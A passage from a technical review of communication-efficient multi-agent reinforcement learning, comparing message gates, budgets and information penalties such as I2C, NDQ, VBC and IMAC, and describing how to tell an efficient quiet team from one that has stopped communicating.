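The random version is the most useful comparison because it shows that whom I2C agents asked mattered, as well as how many messages they sent. I2C agents contacted over 80% of visible teammates early in an episode, while choosing landmarks, and about 10% by the end.

I2C's lead over the older communication methods IC3Net and TarMAC is less convincing, because teams using either one occupied fewer than one landmark on average, far worse than a team that never communicates. NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020) records that two reviewers were concerned about these low scores.

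In Traffic Junction, Ding and colleagues used a similar label to decide when TarMAC's cars should request messages. Messages fell by 34% at the medium junction and 37% at the hard one. Success stayed about the same at the medium junction (97.9% compared with 97.6%) and rose from 89.2% to 92.2% at the hard one. This medium junction is a weaker test of communication than Singh and colleagues' version, because silent cars avoided collisions in 79% of episodes here, compared with 3% in theirs.

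I2C's label can also miss valuable messages. Both sets of probabilities are conditioned on every agent's observations, and they differ only in whether they are also conditioned on $j$'s action. In Secret, the critic's input therefore includes the secret. An uninformed agent's best action is the same whatever the informed agent does, so the divergence is zero, and the network would learn never to request a message worth 3.6 points. The label is better suited to tasks where agents need to know what their teammates are about to do, such as choosing different landmarks, than to tasks where they need to know what their teammates have seen.

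### Sending when beliefs differ

Kaman's fixed rule, which replaces IC3Net's trained gate, compares what two agents believe. A small layer turns each agent's hidden state into a belief $b$, a set of probabilities over eight categories that have no preset meaning. Agent $i$ communicates with agent $j$ if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(b_i^{t-1} \,\|\, b_j^{t-1}\big) > \varepsilon$$

The idea is that agents with similar beliefs have little information to exchange, while a predator that has found the prey has very different beliefs from one still searching. Kaman tested four values of ε in the mixed version of Predator-Prey, with five seeds each. The table shows the average number of steps per episode (lower is better) and the success rate.

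| Gate | 10×10: steps | 10×10: success | 20×20: steps | 20×20: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC3Net | 27.22 | 88.6% | 75.31 | 31% |
| KL, ε = 0.1 | 27.67 | 86.4% | 75.49 | 28% |
| KL, ε = 0.3 | 27.26 | 84.7% | 74.21 | 35% |
| KL, ε = 0.5 | 28.13 | 87.4% | 73.84 | 42% |
| KL, ε = 1.0 | 28.73 | 86.9% | 75.60 | 35% |

On the smaller grid, IC3Net beat the KL gate at every threshold, though by only 0.04 steps at ε = 0.3. On the larger grid, the best KL gate finished 1.47 steps sooner than IC3Net, which is about the size of the spread between seeds (1.82 steps for IC3Net and 1.20 for the KL gate). The KL gate's 11-point lead in success is stronger evidence. A t-test on the published averages and spreads gives a p-value of about 0.05, but it doesn't account for ε = 0.5 being the best of four thresholds on the same runs.

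All these teams also performed poorly on the larger grid. Episodes end after 80 steps, so an average of 75 means most runs barely finished in time or didn't finish. Kaman could not reproduce the 52.4 steps that Singh and colleagues reported for IC3Net on this grid, and suspects they tuned settings they didn't report. Any benefit from the gate in these poorly trained teams may not carry over to well-trained ones.

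The KL gate did not save messages either. At ε = 0.5, its communication rate settled at about 38%. IC3Net communicated less than the KL gate at every threshold, so any gain in success came with more communication.

The rule also has a practical problem, because agent $i$ can't calculate the divergence without knowing agent $j$'s belief. Kaman uses beliefs from the previous step so that the gate doesn't depend on a message that hasn't arrived yet, but agent $j$ still has to send its previous belief. A belief has 8 numbers and a hidden state has 128, so exchanging beliefs at every step adds about 6% of the data that constant communication would use. Every agent also has to transmit at every step, so the gate doesn't reduce the number of transmissions, which matters if each one uses energy or a slot on a shared channel.

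The formula also contradicts the paper's description of the start of each episode, when every agent's belief is uniform. Kaman writes that all agents therefore communicate at the first step, "since uniform distributions have zero KL divergence". But under the formula, the gate starts closed, because zero is below every threshold tested. It opens as beliefs move apart, but according to the paper, it starts to block messages at that point. In Secret, a gate that is closed at the first step would delay the broadcast when it is most valuable.

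It is also unclear what trains the beliefs. Kaman says the policy loss does, but the agent's actions and value estimates are computed directly from the hidden state, and the gate passes no gradient back. Unless the code contains a connection that the paper doesn't describe, the belief layer keeps its random starting weights. The divergence would then still reflect differences between hidden states, but in an arbitrary way.

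A third task, in which three agents had to cover three landmarks, adds to these doubts. The communication rate was 1.0 at every ε from 0.5 to 10, but the formula closes the gate at the first step, so the gate can't have been following it. With the gate always open, changing ε should have made no difference, yet average reward ranged from −237.5 to −218.3. This 19-point range is larger than the 12-point lead over IC3Net that Kaman attributes to better internal representations.

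Kaman names *T2MAC* (2024), whose agents also choose when and with whom to communicate, as the closest earlier work, but leaves a comparison with it for later. Without that comparison, and another with a random gate that sends equally often, the results are weak evidence that differing beliefs are a good trigger.

### Sending when an agent's own uncertainty changes

An agent can decide when to send a message without knowing a teammate's belief, by measuring how far its own belief has moved since its last message. Williamson and colleagues used this idea for planning agents in 2009. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues applied a simpler version to a search task and found that sending far fewer messages improved the result.

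Four agents start in the corners of a 50×50 grid and have 200 steps to find a target that doesn't move. Each sees a 5×5 patch around itself, keeps a probability that the target is in each cell, and walks towards the most likely cell. The team succeeds when two, three or all four agents reach the target, depending on the setting. The researchers wrote all these rules by hand, so the agents understand each other's messages from the start.

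A message contains the sender's five most likely cells, their probabilities, and the sender's entropy:

$$H = -\sum_c b(c)\ln b(c)$$

Entropy is highest when every cell is equally likely and zero when the agent is certain. Under the gated rule, an agent sends a message only if its entropy has changed by at least θ = 0.20 since its last one. An agent whose belief is spread evenly over the remaining cells must rule out 18% of them before it sends again. At about five new cells per step, this would take roughly 90 steps of searching without finding the target. Finding the target cuts entropy sharply and triggers a message at once.

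The next table shows the results when two agents have to reach the target.

| What agents send | Success | Messages per episode | Failures with herding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.4% | 0 | not reported |
| Best guess, every step | 38.8% | 1,856 | 96.3% |
| Five likeliest cells, every step | 63.9% | 1,537 | 99.0% |
| Five likeliest cells, when entropy changes | 73.4% | 19 | 6.2% |

In all three settings, the number of messages per episode fell from 1,500–1,950 to fewer than 30. When two agents were needed, the gated teams took about seven more steps to succeed, but they succeeded more often.

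Farr and colleagues call a failure "malignant epistemic herding" if the agents' beliefs are close together at the end. They report rates of 0.990 and 0.062, which must be shares of failed episodes, because a team that succeeds in 63.9% of episodes can't fail this way in 99% of them. As a share of all episodes, such herding fell from about 36% to 1.6%.

The herding rate alone is a misleading reason to send less. Agents that never communicate rarely end up with the same belief, so their failures don't count as herding, even though they fail more often. The increase in success from 63.9% to 73.4% is better evidence for sending less, and it is too large to be chance with at least 1,000 episodes per setting.

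The way agents combine messages explains how frequent ones do harm. A receiver updates its belief in cell $c$ by

$$b'(c) \propto b(c) + \sum_j w_j\, m_j(c)$$

where $m_j(c)$ is the probability in sender $j$'s message and the weights $w_j$ add up to 1, with more weight on senders with lower entropy. Suppose that nobody has found anything, but all four agents happen to list the same five cells with the same probabilities. Each update then doubles those cells' probabilities relative to the rest, although no agent has learned anything. Starting from 5 cells in 2,500, those five would hold half of the total belief after about nine steps. All four agents would then walk towards the same arbitrary place and leave the rest of the grid unsearched.

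A receiver that remembered what each teammate had already reported could avoid this double counting without a gate. The benefit of sending less may therefore be smaller for teams that combine messages better.

Farr and colleagues also varied θ in the setting where three agents must reach the target. Raising θ from zero to 0.05, the smallest nonzero threshold, cut messages from 1,605 to 51 but barely changed success, which went from 62.9% to 61.5%. Raising θ to 0.35 removed only another 30 messages, but success rose to 75.5%. The most harmful messages may have been the few that agents sent after small changes in belief, before they had found anything.

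The researchers chose θ = 0.20 because it gave the lowest herding rate. Its success rate was 69.5%, so a designer who mainly wants to find the target would choose 0.35. The gate works across a wide range of thresholds because finding the target changes entropy far more than ordinary searching does. In a task where useful information arrives in small pieces, the threshold would have to be chosen more carefully.

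### Who should be uncertain, the sender or the receiver?

*Early to Share, Late to Save* (Gupta, Yakolli and Gautam, 2026) reports that a learned gate made agents communicate when they were sure, although it seems more natural to communicate when unsure. Two agents follow written directions through photographed buildings, and each can send at most one, three or five messages. One walks the whole route, and the other starts halfway along it, so it has information about the area near the goal.

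Gupta and colleagues first ran the agents without messages. They labelled a step as critical for an agent if it chose the wrong move while its partner chose the right one. A gate then learned to predict these labels from the agent's hidden state and its remaining budget. This avoids the noise of REINFORCE, but the labels seem to select the wrong sender. The gate makes an agent send a message when that agent needs help, but the help would have to come from its partner. The partner's correct move is also only weak evidence that it could help, since the two agents are in different places.

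With a budget of three, the gate opened on 83% of the first three steps and on 1% of the next four. Agents gave their chosen move an average probability of 0.453 when they sent a message and 0.413 when they didn't. The difference is small and may arise because agents are more confident early in a route, when the gate usually opens.

The budget explains only some of the early sending. A gate that opens at every step uses up three messages in three steps. But with a budget of five, the gate opened on only 12% of the next four steps, even though agents usually had messages left.

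Gupta and colleagues judged message timing by how similar the agents' hidden states became. The learned gate increased similarity by 0.072 in total, compared with 0.020 for random timing and 0.017 for sending when the agent was least certain. But sending at every step until the budget ran out did slightly better, at 0.078, and needs no trained gate.

The messages hardly affected navigation. In new buildings, the agent that walked the whole route succeeded 8.9% of the time with the gate, 8.7% without messages and 9.2% when trained alone. The paper wrongly states that 8.9% exceeds the single agent's result. In familiar buildings, messages lowered success slightly, from 20.9% to 20.1%. These results show when one gate opened, but not that its timing was useful.

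Still, a sender can have good reason to send messages when it is confident. In Secret, the only agent with useful information knows the answer from the first step, and Farr and colleagues' agents send their most useful message when they become almost certain. A sender's uncertainty is a poor trigger because uncertain agents often have little to report. It makes more sense for an uncertain receiver to request a message, as in Kalinowska and colleagues' maze, where the listener could recognise a junction and ask for directions.

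In *Communication Learning in Multi-Agent Systems from Graph Modeling Perspective*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2024) let the receiver decide whether communication happens. Their system, CommFormer, first learns which agents should be connected, keeping 40% of the possible links. Each agent then learns a gate that uses the agent's current observation to determine whether to accept messages at that step.

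On easy StarCraft maps, teams won every game with or without the gate. On the hardest maps, the gate often reduced the win rate, for instance from 96.9% to 83.3% on 6h_vs_8z, where a comparable team with no communication won 93.8%. On 5m_vs_6m, however, the gated team won 92.7%, compared with 89.6% for the team with permanent links and 81.3% for the team with no communication.

Giving the gate a memory of earlier steps made it perform much worse, and the win rate on 6h_vs_8z fell to 46.9%. Hu, Shen and colleagues suggest that old information distorted the gate's decisions. The harm from memory may be specific to their design, since an agent in Secret needs memory to track whether it has already received the answer. A receiver's gate saves bandwidth only if its decision reaches the sender before the sender transmits.

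### Asking when messages arrive late

If a reply takes several steps to arrive, a receiver also has to consider whether the information will still be useful. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Gain and Delay Cost under Cross-Timestep Delays*, give each possible request a score:

$$\text{score} = \big[Q(m_{\text{late}}) - Q(\varnothing)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(m_{\text{now}}) \,\|\, \pi(m_{\text{late}})\big)$$

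The bracket is a critic's estimate of the late message's value, with $\varnothing$ meaning no message. The second term measures how differently the agent would act if the message were up to date. Here λ sets the weight of lateness, not a penalty per message. A network learns to predict the score from what the receiver knows, and the agent sends a request only if the prediction is positive.

This trigger is a closer measure of a message's value than the difference between two beliefs. It also offers some protection against agents falling silent, because during training the critic evaluates every pair of agents, including pairs where no message arrived. Its estimates can therefore keep improving while the gate is closed, unlike those of a REINFORCE gate.

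Gao and colleagues tested their full system, which also predicts future observations so that messages are less outdated on arrival. In tests with delays of one to five steps, it won 73% of games on the StarCraft map 1o_10b_vs_1r under the most difficult delays, compared with 45% for the best of seven other methods. When they removed parts of the system in a navigation task, leaving out the predictions hurt performance the most, so the trigger explains only part of the system's advantage.

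They varied λ on a second map, from zero to ten times a default that gives the two terms a similar scale. Values around the default worked best. The win rate fell when the system ignored lateness and also when it weighted lateness too heavily, and the researchers attribute the second drop to the loss of useful messages. The system assumes that requests arrive instantly, so it doesn't count the delay or bandwidth of sending them.

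### Choosing the threshold

A threshold has to be tuned for each task, just like λ. In Kaman's results, the best ε on the large grid was 0.5, while on the small grid 0.3 gave the fewest steps. Its meaning also depends on the size of the belief. If a teammate's belief is uniform over $K$ categories, the divergence from a sender's belief $b$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b \,\|\, \text{uniform}) = \ln K - H(b) \le \ln K$$

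The limit is 0.69 with two categories, so a gate with ε = 1 would never let a fully informed agent send a message to one that knows nothing. The same gate can allow messages with eight categories, where the limit is 2.08. Kaman's gate became erratic with 16 categories, with agents communicating almost constantly under some seeds and rarely under others.

A threshold that is too high can silence a team even when messages carry no penalty. The risk is greatest early in training if the trigger uses learned beliefs, because an untrained network often gives every agent a similar belief, so the divergence is small and the gate stays closed when the agents should be developing a protocol. A penalized gate can learn to reopen when messages become valuable, but training does not adjust a fixed rule, so the designer has to notice the silence and lower the threshold.

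Ding and colleagues set I2C's threshold, δ, as a percentile of measured values, which removes the problem of scale. In the landmark task, lowering δ from the 90th percentile to the 70th increased reward, but lowering it to the 50th made learning worse. The percentile is taken over the training data, so it doesn't fix how often the trained agents communicate. In Traffic Junction they used the 95th percentile, which labels 5% of samples as worth a request, yet cars at the medium junction still communicated about 66% as often as under TarMAC. A designer should therefore measure the trained team's communication rate.

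Another option is to adjust the threshold during training. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes rules that raise it when the team learns well with fewer messages and lower it when learning stalls. Kaman proposes setting ε from a running average of the divergence, which would adapt to the scale of the beliefs but not respond to a drop in reward. Lowering the threshold when reward falls gives a silent team a chance to recover, provided the trainer compares the team's reward with what it earned when communicating freely. A team that has been silent from the start has no drop to detect, so it is safer to begin with the gate open and raise the threshold only after messages have started to improve the reward.

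## Charging for the information in messages instead of their number

Message penalties, budgets and triggers mostly treat a message as one unit, which an agent either sends or withholds. A penalty can also apply to the amount of information in a message. The agent can then drop the parts its teammates don't need and keep the rest, so the message shrinks gradually. Two methods from 2019, NDQ and variance-based control, used this idea to remove most of the traffic in StarCraft battles with little effect on win rates. But if the penalty is too high, agents may send the same message whatever they see, so it carries no information.

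### Measuring information in bits

The entropy formula that Farr and colleagues applied to beliefs also works for messages, and it gives the result in bits when the logarithms are base 2. If an agent always sends the same message, the entropy is zero. A choice between two equally likely messages has 1 bit of entropy, and a choice among four has 2 bits. In Secret, naming one of 20 equally likely actions takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits.

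Entropy counts useless content as well as useful content. Mutual information measures how much a message $M$ reduces uncertainty about something else, such as the receiver's action $A$:

$$I(A;M) = H(A) - H(A \mid M)$$

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) uses this quantity to measure how strongly messages on an unreliable channel affect behavior.

Suppose a treasure is equally likely to be behind any of four doors, and the receiver opens a door based on the sender's message. If the message names the treasure's door, it has 2 bits of entropy and 2 bits of mutual information with the action. If it only narrows the choice to two doors, both figures fall to 1 bit. If it names the door and adds the result of a coin toss, its entropy rises to 3 bits, but the mutual information stays at 2 bits.

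A penalty on entropy gives agents a reason to leave out the coin toss, which a penalty per message doesn't. It can also lead them to leave out useful content if the benefit is smaller than the added penalty. If a message contains two one-bit facts, worth 1 point and 0.2 points to the team, an agent with a penalty per message sends both facts when the penalty is below 1.2 and neither when it is above. With a penalty of 0.5 per bit, the agent sends only the first fact.

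### Rewarding informative messages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions via Communication Minimization*, introduced NDQ. For each message from agent $i$ to agent $j$, training tries to maximise

$$I(A_j; M_{ij} \mid T_j, M_{(-i)j}) - \beta H(M_{ij})$$

Here $T_j$ is what agent $j$ has seen and done, $M_{(-i)j}$ is the set of messages it has received from teammates other than $i$, and β sets how heavily entropy is penalized. The first term rewards a message for affecting the receiver's action in ways the receiver's other information doesn't predict. Without the second term, the encoder could give every situation its own message, whether or not that was useful.

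Both terms are hard to calculate, so NDQ approximates them. Each message is a short vector of means μ plus random noise with a variance of 1. A separate network predicts the receiver's action from its history and messages, and NDQ uses the prediction error in place of the first term. The second term is replaced by a penalty of $\beta\|\mu\|^2/2$, which pulls each component of μ towards zero unless it helps. After training, agents leave out components close to zero, and send nothing if every component is. The paper calls these components "bits", but each is a real number and can carry more than one bit.

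A small task with three sensors shows how β affects the result. Two sensors must scan an area together to locate a target. Area 1 always has a target, worth 20 points, and area 2 has one half the time, worth 30. Each scan subtracts 5 points. Sensor 1 should switch off when the target in area 2 appears, but it can't detect that target. A team without messages earned 12.5 points per step, while perfect coordination would earn 15, so this one bit of information is worth 2.5 points per step.

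| β | What the sensors learned to send |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | Sensors 2 and 3 both report to sensor 1, though one report would do |
| 0.001 | Only sensor 3 reports to sensor 1 |
| 1 | Every component is small enough to be dropped |

In StarCraft, the researchers shortened the units' sight range from 9 to 2 to make communication more important. During testing, they removed the 80% of messages with the smallest averages, and win rates on six maps changed little. Win rates fell sharply when the researchers removed all messages, so the agents still relied on the remaining 20% and had not learned to play without communicating.

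The researchers chose the 80% figure themselves, so the penalty didn't produce it. They used β = 0.00001, the setting that left a redundant report in the sensor task. The penalty probably helped mainly by sorting messages by usefulness. When the researchers removed the 80% of messages with the lowest attention weights from a version of TarMAC, performance dropped substantially.

### Penalizing variance

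Zhang, Zhang and Lin (2019), in *Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Variance Based Control*, gave messages a fixed role from the start. Each agent calculates a score for every possible action. A message contains one number per action, and the receiver adds these numbers to its own scores. If all the numbers in a message are equal, it can't change which action scores highest. The method, VBC, therefore penalizes the variance of the numbers within each message:

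$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(m_i)$$

After training, an agent asks for help only if its two highest scores differ by less than a threshold $\delta_1$. A teammate replies only if the variance of its message is at least $\delta_2$.

In the paper's example, $\delta_1$ is 1.0 and $\delta_2$ is 0.02. An agent whose actions score 0.1, 1.6 and 3.8 doesn't request messages, because its best action leads by 2.2, which is more than $\delta_1$. When the scores are 0.1, 2.2 and 2.3, the lead is only 0.1, so the agent sends a request. One teammate replies because its message has a variance of 0.044, which is above $\delta_2$. Another stays silent because its message has a variance of only 0.007. The reply changes the agent's scores to 0.14, 2.6 and 2.2, and it switches from the third action to the second.

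The variance test is approximate. A message with $k$ numbers and variance $v$ can change the difference between two scores by up to $\sqrt{2kv}$. For the silent teammate, this limit is $\sqrt{2 \times 3 \times 0.007}$, or about 0.2, which is enough to reverse a lead of 0.1. If requests included the size of the lead, each teammate could check whether its message would change the decision.

VBC also shows why a penalty on content can be gentler than a penalty per message. Suppose that a message of small size $a$ reduces the task loss by $ca$ and adds a variance penalty of $\lambda a^2$. The best size is then

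$$a = \frac{c}{2\lambda}$$

If a message helps at all, doubling the penalty halves it but never reduces it to zero, because a faint message can help without the receiver first learning a code. But halving a message cuts its variance to a quarter, which may put it below the threshold $\delta_2$ and silence the team. A designer who raises λ should therefore check $\delta_2$ again.

On six StarCraft maps, VBC won more often than teams without communication and about as often as teams that always communicated. With VBC, between 4% and 36% of possible pairs of agents communicated at each step, compared with 33% to 67% for SchedNet, which lets a fixed number of agents broadcast. The claim that VBC reduces traffic by a factor of 2 to 10 is based on this comparison. The factor partly depends on the share of agents that SchedNet lets broadcast, which the researchers chose themselves and usually set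 to about half of the team. They also treat the overhead of requests as negligible because requests contain no data, but it isn't negligible for a radio that sends a long header with every transmission.

A better comparison is with teams that always communicate. An extended version of the paper reports a navigation task with six agents, in which VBC used 8.8% of possible links. Its agents finished an average of 2.69 units from their destinations, compared to 2.99 for agents that always communicated and 3.89 for agents that never did. VBC's agents collided about as rarely as those that always communicated.

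### Fitting messages into a channel

Limiting how many agents may send, as SchedNet does, doesn't limit how much they send. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Efficient Multi-agent Communication*, note that a single large message can fill the whole channel. Their method, IMAC, limits entropy instead. If a noiseless channel has bandwidth $B$ and distinguishes $K$ signal levels, it carries at most $2B\log_2 K$ bits per second. With $n$ messages per second, the average entropy of a message therefore has to satisfy

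$$H(M) \le \frac{2B\log_2 K}{n}$$

This limit applies after rounding the message to a finite set of values. For example, a 100 Hz channel with four signal levels carries 400 bits per second, so 50 messages per second can carry at most 8 bits each.

IMAC maximizes reward minus β times the mutual information between a message and what its sender knows. Researchers call this trade-off an information bottleneck, and Farooq and Iqbal combine it with their 16-symbol messages. In practice, IMAC penalizes the distance between the sender's distribution of messages and a fixed bell curve that doesn't depend on what the sender knows. In a navigation task, reward fell when the penalty was too strong, because compression removed useful information, and when it was too weak, because the remaining noise slowed learning.

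The researchers also tested trained teams on narrower channels, which they simulated by reducing the variance of messages. IMAC lost less reward than an ordinary communicating team. But making numbers smaller removes information only if the channel also adds noise or rounds them, since otherwise a receiver could scale them back up.

Duan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Bandwidth-constrained Variational Message Encoding for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of this noise during training using their method, BVME, which has a penalty like IMAC's. Agents won 6 to 8 percentage points more games when they acted on the noisy messages that the penalty applied to than when they acted on noise-free averages. When agents use the noise-free averages, the encoder can keep fine detail in them and largely avoid the limit.

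With messages a sixth as long, BVME won 91.6% of games on one StarCraft map, compared with 86.8% for the same kind of team without the penalty. On another map, it won 84.1%, compared with 78.8%. The designer sets the message length, and the penalty influences what information the messages carry. The best penalty weight differed fourfold between the two maps, so this method needs tuning for each task too.

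### Two designs from 2026

Zhang, Zhong and Yu (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol*, add an efficiency term to the training loss of existing systems. They divide a team's average message entropy $H$ by its success rate $S$ to get an efficiency index, where lower is better. In training, they use a smoother version with an adjustable weight:

$$L + w\,H\,(1 - 0.5S), \qquad w = \frac{0.01\,L}{H\,(1 - 0.5S)}$$

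The weight $w$ also has a minimum and a maximum. Between these limits, the success rate cancels out, and the whole term equals 1% of the original loss. When $w$ is at its maximum, a higher success rate reduces the pressure. The formula therefore doesn't match the paper's description of easing the pressure while agents perform poorly and increasing it as they improve.

The index also measures something other than the entropy of messages. It treats the numbers inside one message as if they were probabilities:

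$$p_k = \frac{|m_k|}{\sum_l |m_l|}$$

The index assigns an entropy of zero to a sender that chooses equally often between (1, 0) and (0, 1), even though that sender conveys 1 bit. It assigns 1 bit to a sender that always sends (1, 1), which conveys nothing. The term therefore encourages agents to concentrate each message in a few numbers, which may help learning but doesn't necessarily reduce the information sent.

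The researchers tested it on five systems in Traffic Junction with five cars and three seeds. The table shows the best success rate during training and the number of messages per epoch at the end.

| System | Success, without term | Success, with term | Messages, without term | Messages, with term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 90.4% | 100% | 832,000 | 771,000 |
| CommNet | 74.8% | 91.6% | 821,000 | 765,000 |
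| TarMAC | 78.9% | 98.3% | 958,000 | 965,000 |
| GA-Comm | 97.5% | 96.2% | 774,000 | 772,000 |
| IC3Net | 87.4% | 99.8% | 682,000 | 699,000 |

Success rose in four of the five systems, while traffic fell by at most 7% and rose slightly for TarMAC and IC3Net. The paper's claimed savings of almost 50% come from comparing these teams with ones that exchange messages twice per step. Some of the gains in success may be due to chance. Without the term, success rates had a spread of 29 percentage points for CommNet and 17 for IC3Net, so one poor run out of three could explain much of the difference.

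MARC, the system in Pina, De Silva and Artaud's *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), trains messages to help predict the agents' next observations instead of penalizing the information in them. A recurrent network predicts the next observation from earlier observations and messages, and MARC adds the network's squared error to the task loss. Like the autoencoder in Karten and colleagues' IMGS-MAC, this added loss trains the encoder before receivers know how to use its messages.

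A teammate may not need a message that helps predict an observation. In Secret, the informed agent's earlier observations already reveal the rewarded action, so including that action in a message wouldn't improve the prediction. MARC still relies on the task reward to make agents share such information. In a predator-prey task with four agents, where trying to catch prey alone carried a penalty, only MARC and CommNet succeeded at the two higher penalties.

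MARC compresses messages in a separate step. A discrete cosine transform rewrites the ten numbers in a message as a sum of slow and fast waves. The sender transmits only some of the wave coefficients, six of the ten at 40% compression, and the receiver uses them to reconstruct an approximate message. Performance fell as compression increased, but agents could still learn. The transform works well for images because neighboring pixels are usually similar, but neighboring numbers in a learned message may not be, so agents have to adapt their messages to it.

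With the prediction loss, the numbers in MARC's messages ranged from about −4 to 4 instead of −10 to 10, and their differential entropy (the version of entropy for continuous numbers) fell from 2.07 to about 1.28. Pina and colleagues take this drop as a sign of more precise messages, but differential entropy depends on the scale of the numbers. Multiplying every message by 0.4 would lower it by at least 0.92, more than the observed drop, without changing what a receiver could learn.

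### When a penalty on information silences a team

Agents can avoid any penalty on message entropy by always sending the same message. The communication rate may stay at 100%, but the receivers learn nothing from the messages. NDQ's informativeness term discourages this because it rewards mutual information between the message and the receiver's action, which is zero when the message is constant.

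Its protection depends on β. A message can't carry more information about the receiver's action than about what the sender knows, so if β is 1 or more, the penalty is always at least as large as the informativeness reward. A constant message is then the best choice for these two terms, and only the task loss gives the agents a reason to communicate. This fits the result in the sensor task, where β = 1 removed every message.

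A lower β can also be too high if the receiver barely uses its messages. Suppose that a sender sees one of two equally likely situations and sends +μ or −μ plus noise. Let $p$ be the probability that the receiver's action doesn't match the situation. As an approximation, treat $p$ as fixed while the message changes. For small μ, the two terms are then about

$$\text{reward} \approx (1-2p)^2\,\frac{\mu^2}{2}, \qquad \text{penalty} = \beta\,\frac{\mu^2}{2}$$

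A faint message grows only if β is below $(1-2p)^2$. This limit is 0.36 if the receiver's action matches the situation 80% of the time, but only 0.01 if it matches 55% of the time. In VBC, the benefit of a faint message grows in proportion to its size, while the penalty grows with the square of its size, so there is no such cutoff.

Wu, Fischer and colleagues found the same kind of cutoff in image recognition (*Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, 2019). They trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with 20% of the labels flipped. When the weight on informativeness was less than 3.25 times the weight on compression, the network did no better than guessing. Above that ratio, accuracy rose sharply. The simple formula gives a similar ratio of 1/0.36, or about 2.8. With very noisy labels, the required ratio could reach about 500.

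An untrained receiver that ignores its messages is like a data set with very noisy labels. Its actions match the situation only half the time ($p$ = 0.5), so the informativeness reward is zero whatever the sender does. NDQ's first term can therefore strengthen a protocol that agents have started to use, but the task loss has to start it. A low β makes this much easier, since at β = 0.001 the receiver's actions need to match the situation only 51.6% of the time. For higher values, it would be safer to start β at zero and raise it once messages affect what receivers do.

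Agents may recover from this kind of silence more easily than from a closed gate. Wu and colleagues prove that a constant message is a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. But if the weight on informativeness is well above the cutoff, some small change to the messages improves the objective. Messages still reach the receivers, so lowering β could let small differences between messages develop into a code again.

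### Fewer bits may need just as many transmissions

In NDQ's version of Hallway, two agents have to reach a goal at the same moment. The agent that arrives next to the goal first sends its partner a very short message, a single number, but repeats it at every step until the partner signals that it is ready.

Headers also limit the saving, as they do for SLIM's short messages. If a message has ten 32-bit numbers and a 200-bit header, cutting it to six numbers removes 40% of the content but only 25% of the bits.

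Low entropy also doesn't reduce traffic unless the agents use a suitable code. A sensor might report "nothing new" on 99% of steps and an alarm on the rest. Its entropy is about 0.08 bits per report, but if it sends each report separately, it still transmits at every step. If silence means "nothing new", the sensor transmits on only 1% of steps and conveys the same information, provided that no alarms get lost. A designer who needs fewer transmissions can combine a penalty on information with a gate and let silence stand for the most common message.

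## Checking whether a quiet team is efficient or has stopped communicating

Penalties, budgets and triggers can all produce a team that sends few messages. A designer can't tell from the message count alone whether the team has learned to pick the useful messages or has lost its protocol. Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, finds that no single method is best for every problem and that the field still lacks standardised benchmarks for system-level measures. A designer therefore has to test each trained team. The checks below work best in order, because the early results help to interpret the later ones.

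### Plot the communication rate and the task reward together

The plot should start at the first episode and show the task reward without the message penalty. If the plotted reward includes the penalty, a team that falls silent appears to improve. In Secret at λ = 0.1, a team that stops sending 248 useless messages gains 24.8 points without getting better at the task.

The order in which the message rate and the reward change helps distinguish the two cases. If the rate drops to almost zero while the reward is still at its starting level, the agents stopped communicating before they had learned a protocol. If the reward rises first and holds steady as the rate falls, the team has probably become efficient. If both fall together late in training, the team is losing useful messages. A high rate with a reward that never rises suggests that receivers ignore the messages or can't interpret them.

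A brief drop in performance doesn't necessarily mean that a team has stopped communicating. When Hu and colleagues trained ETCNet's gates under three bandwidth limits, tighter limits hurt performance more early on, but it later returned to near its best level in all three cases. The final communication rates were 46%, 24% and 14%.

The choice of measure can hide a team's silence. Kalinowska and colleagues rightly track success, route directness and number of messages separately, but they average the negative logarithm of the message count. That value isn't finite for an episode with no messages, so anyone who reuses the measure should count silent episodes separately.

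If a team alternates between episodes with and without a message penalty, the plot needs a separate curve for each kind. If the team performs well only in episodes without a penalty, the agents have a protocol but don't use it when messages are penalized. If it performs poorly in both, they probably never developed one.

### Train a silent baseline and an always-on team

These two teams show how much the channel could add. Let $R$ be the average task reward. The share of the channel's value that a gated team keeps is

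$$\text{share kept} = \frac{R_{\text{gated}} - R_{\text{silent}}}{R_{\text{always on}} - R_{\text{silent}}}$$

A team that sends few messages and keeps a share near 1 is efficient. If the share is near 0, the team's messages add almost nothing.

If the always-on team does no better than the silent one, the formula is useless. One possible reason is that the task doesn't need messages. In one of Chauhan and Bera's tasks, two simulated humanoids carry a box by fixed handles, and each can feel where the other is going. Silent pairs succeeded 99.9% of the time, so the gate should close on that task.

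The other possibility is that the always-on team never learned to communicate. *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (2021) reports that adding a communication channel in the RedBlueDoors task changed the average reward by −0.03 with ordinary reinforcement learning, but raised it by 0.81 when an autoencoder gave the messages a meaning. A hand-written message code is an easy way to separate the two explanations, because if agents using it do better than silent agents, messages can help in that task.

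The silent baseline also needs checking. In another of Chauhan and Bera's tasks, a ground vehicle must reach a goal in one of four sectors, and only a flying observer can see which. The trained silent team never succeeded. It learned to stand still and lose 0.004 points at each of 160 steps. A scripted vehicle that picked a sector and drove there succeeded 24% of the time. It could sense the goal on arrival but had no time to try another sector. The team with a learned channel succeeded 98% of the time, so the channel added about 74 percentage points, not the 98 implied by comparison with the trained silent team.

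An always-on team can also be a poor comparison. On the 20×20 Predator-Prey grid, Kaman's CommNet team, which always sends messages, and the team with no channel both had a success rate of zero, while the gated teams reached 28% to 42%. But CommNet trains on the team's average reward and the gated teams train on individual rewards, so the gap can't be attributed to the gate alone. The fairest comparison is the same network, trained the same way, with its gates fixed open.

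### A passable score with no messages

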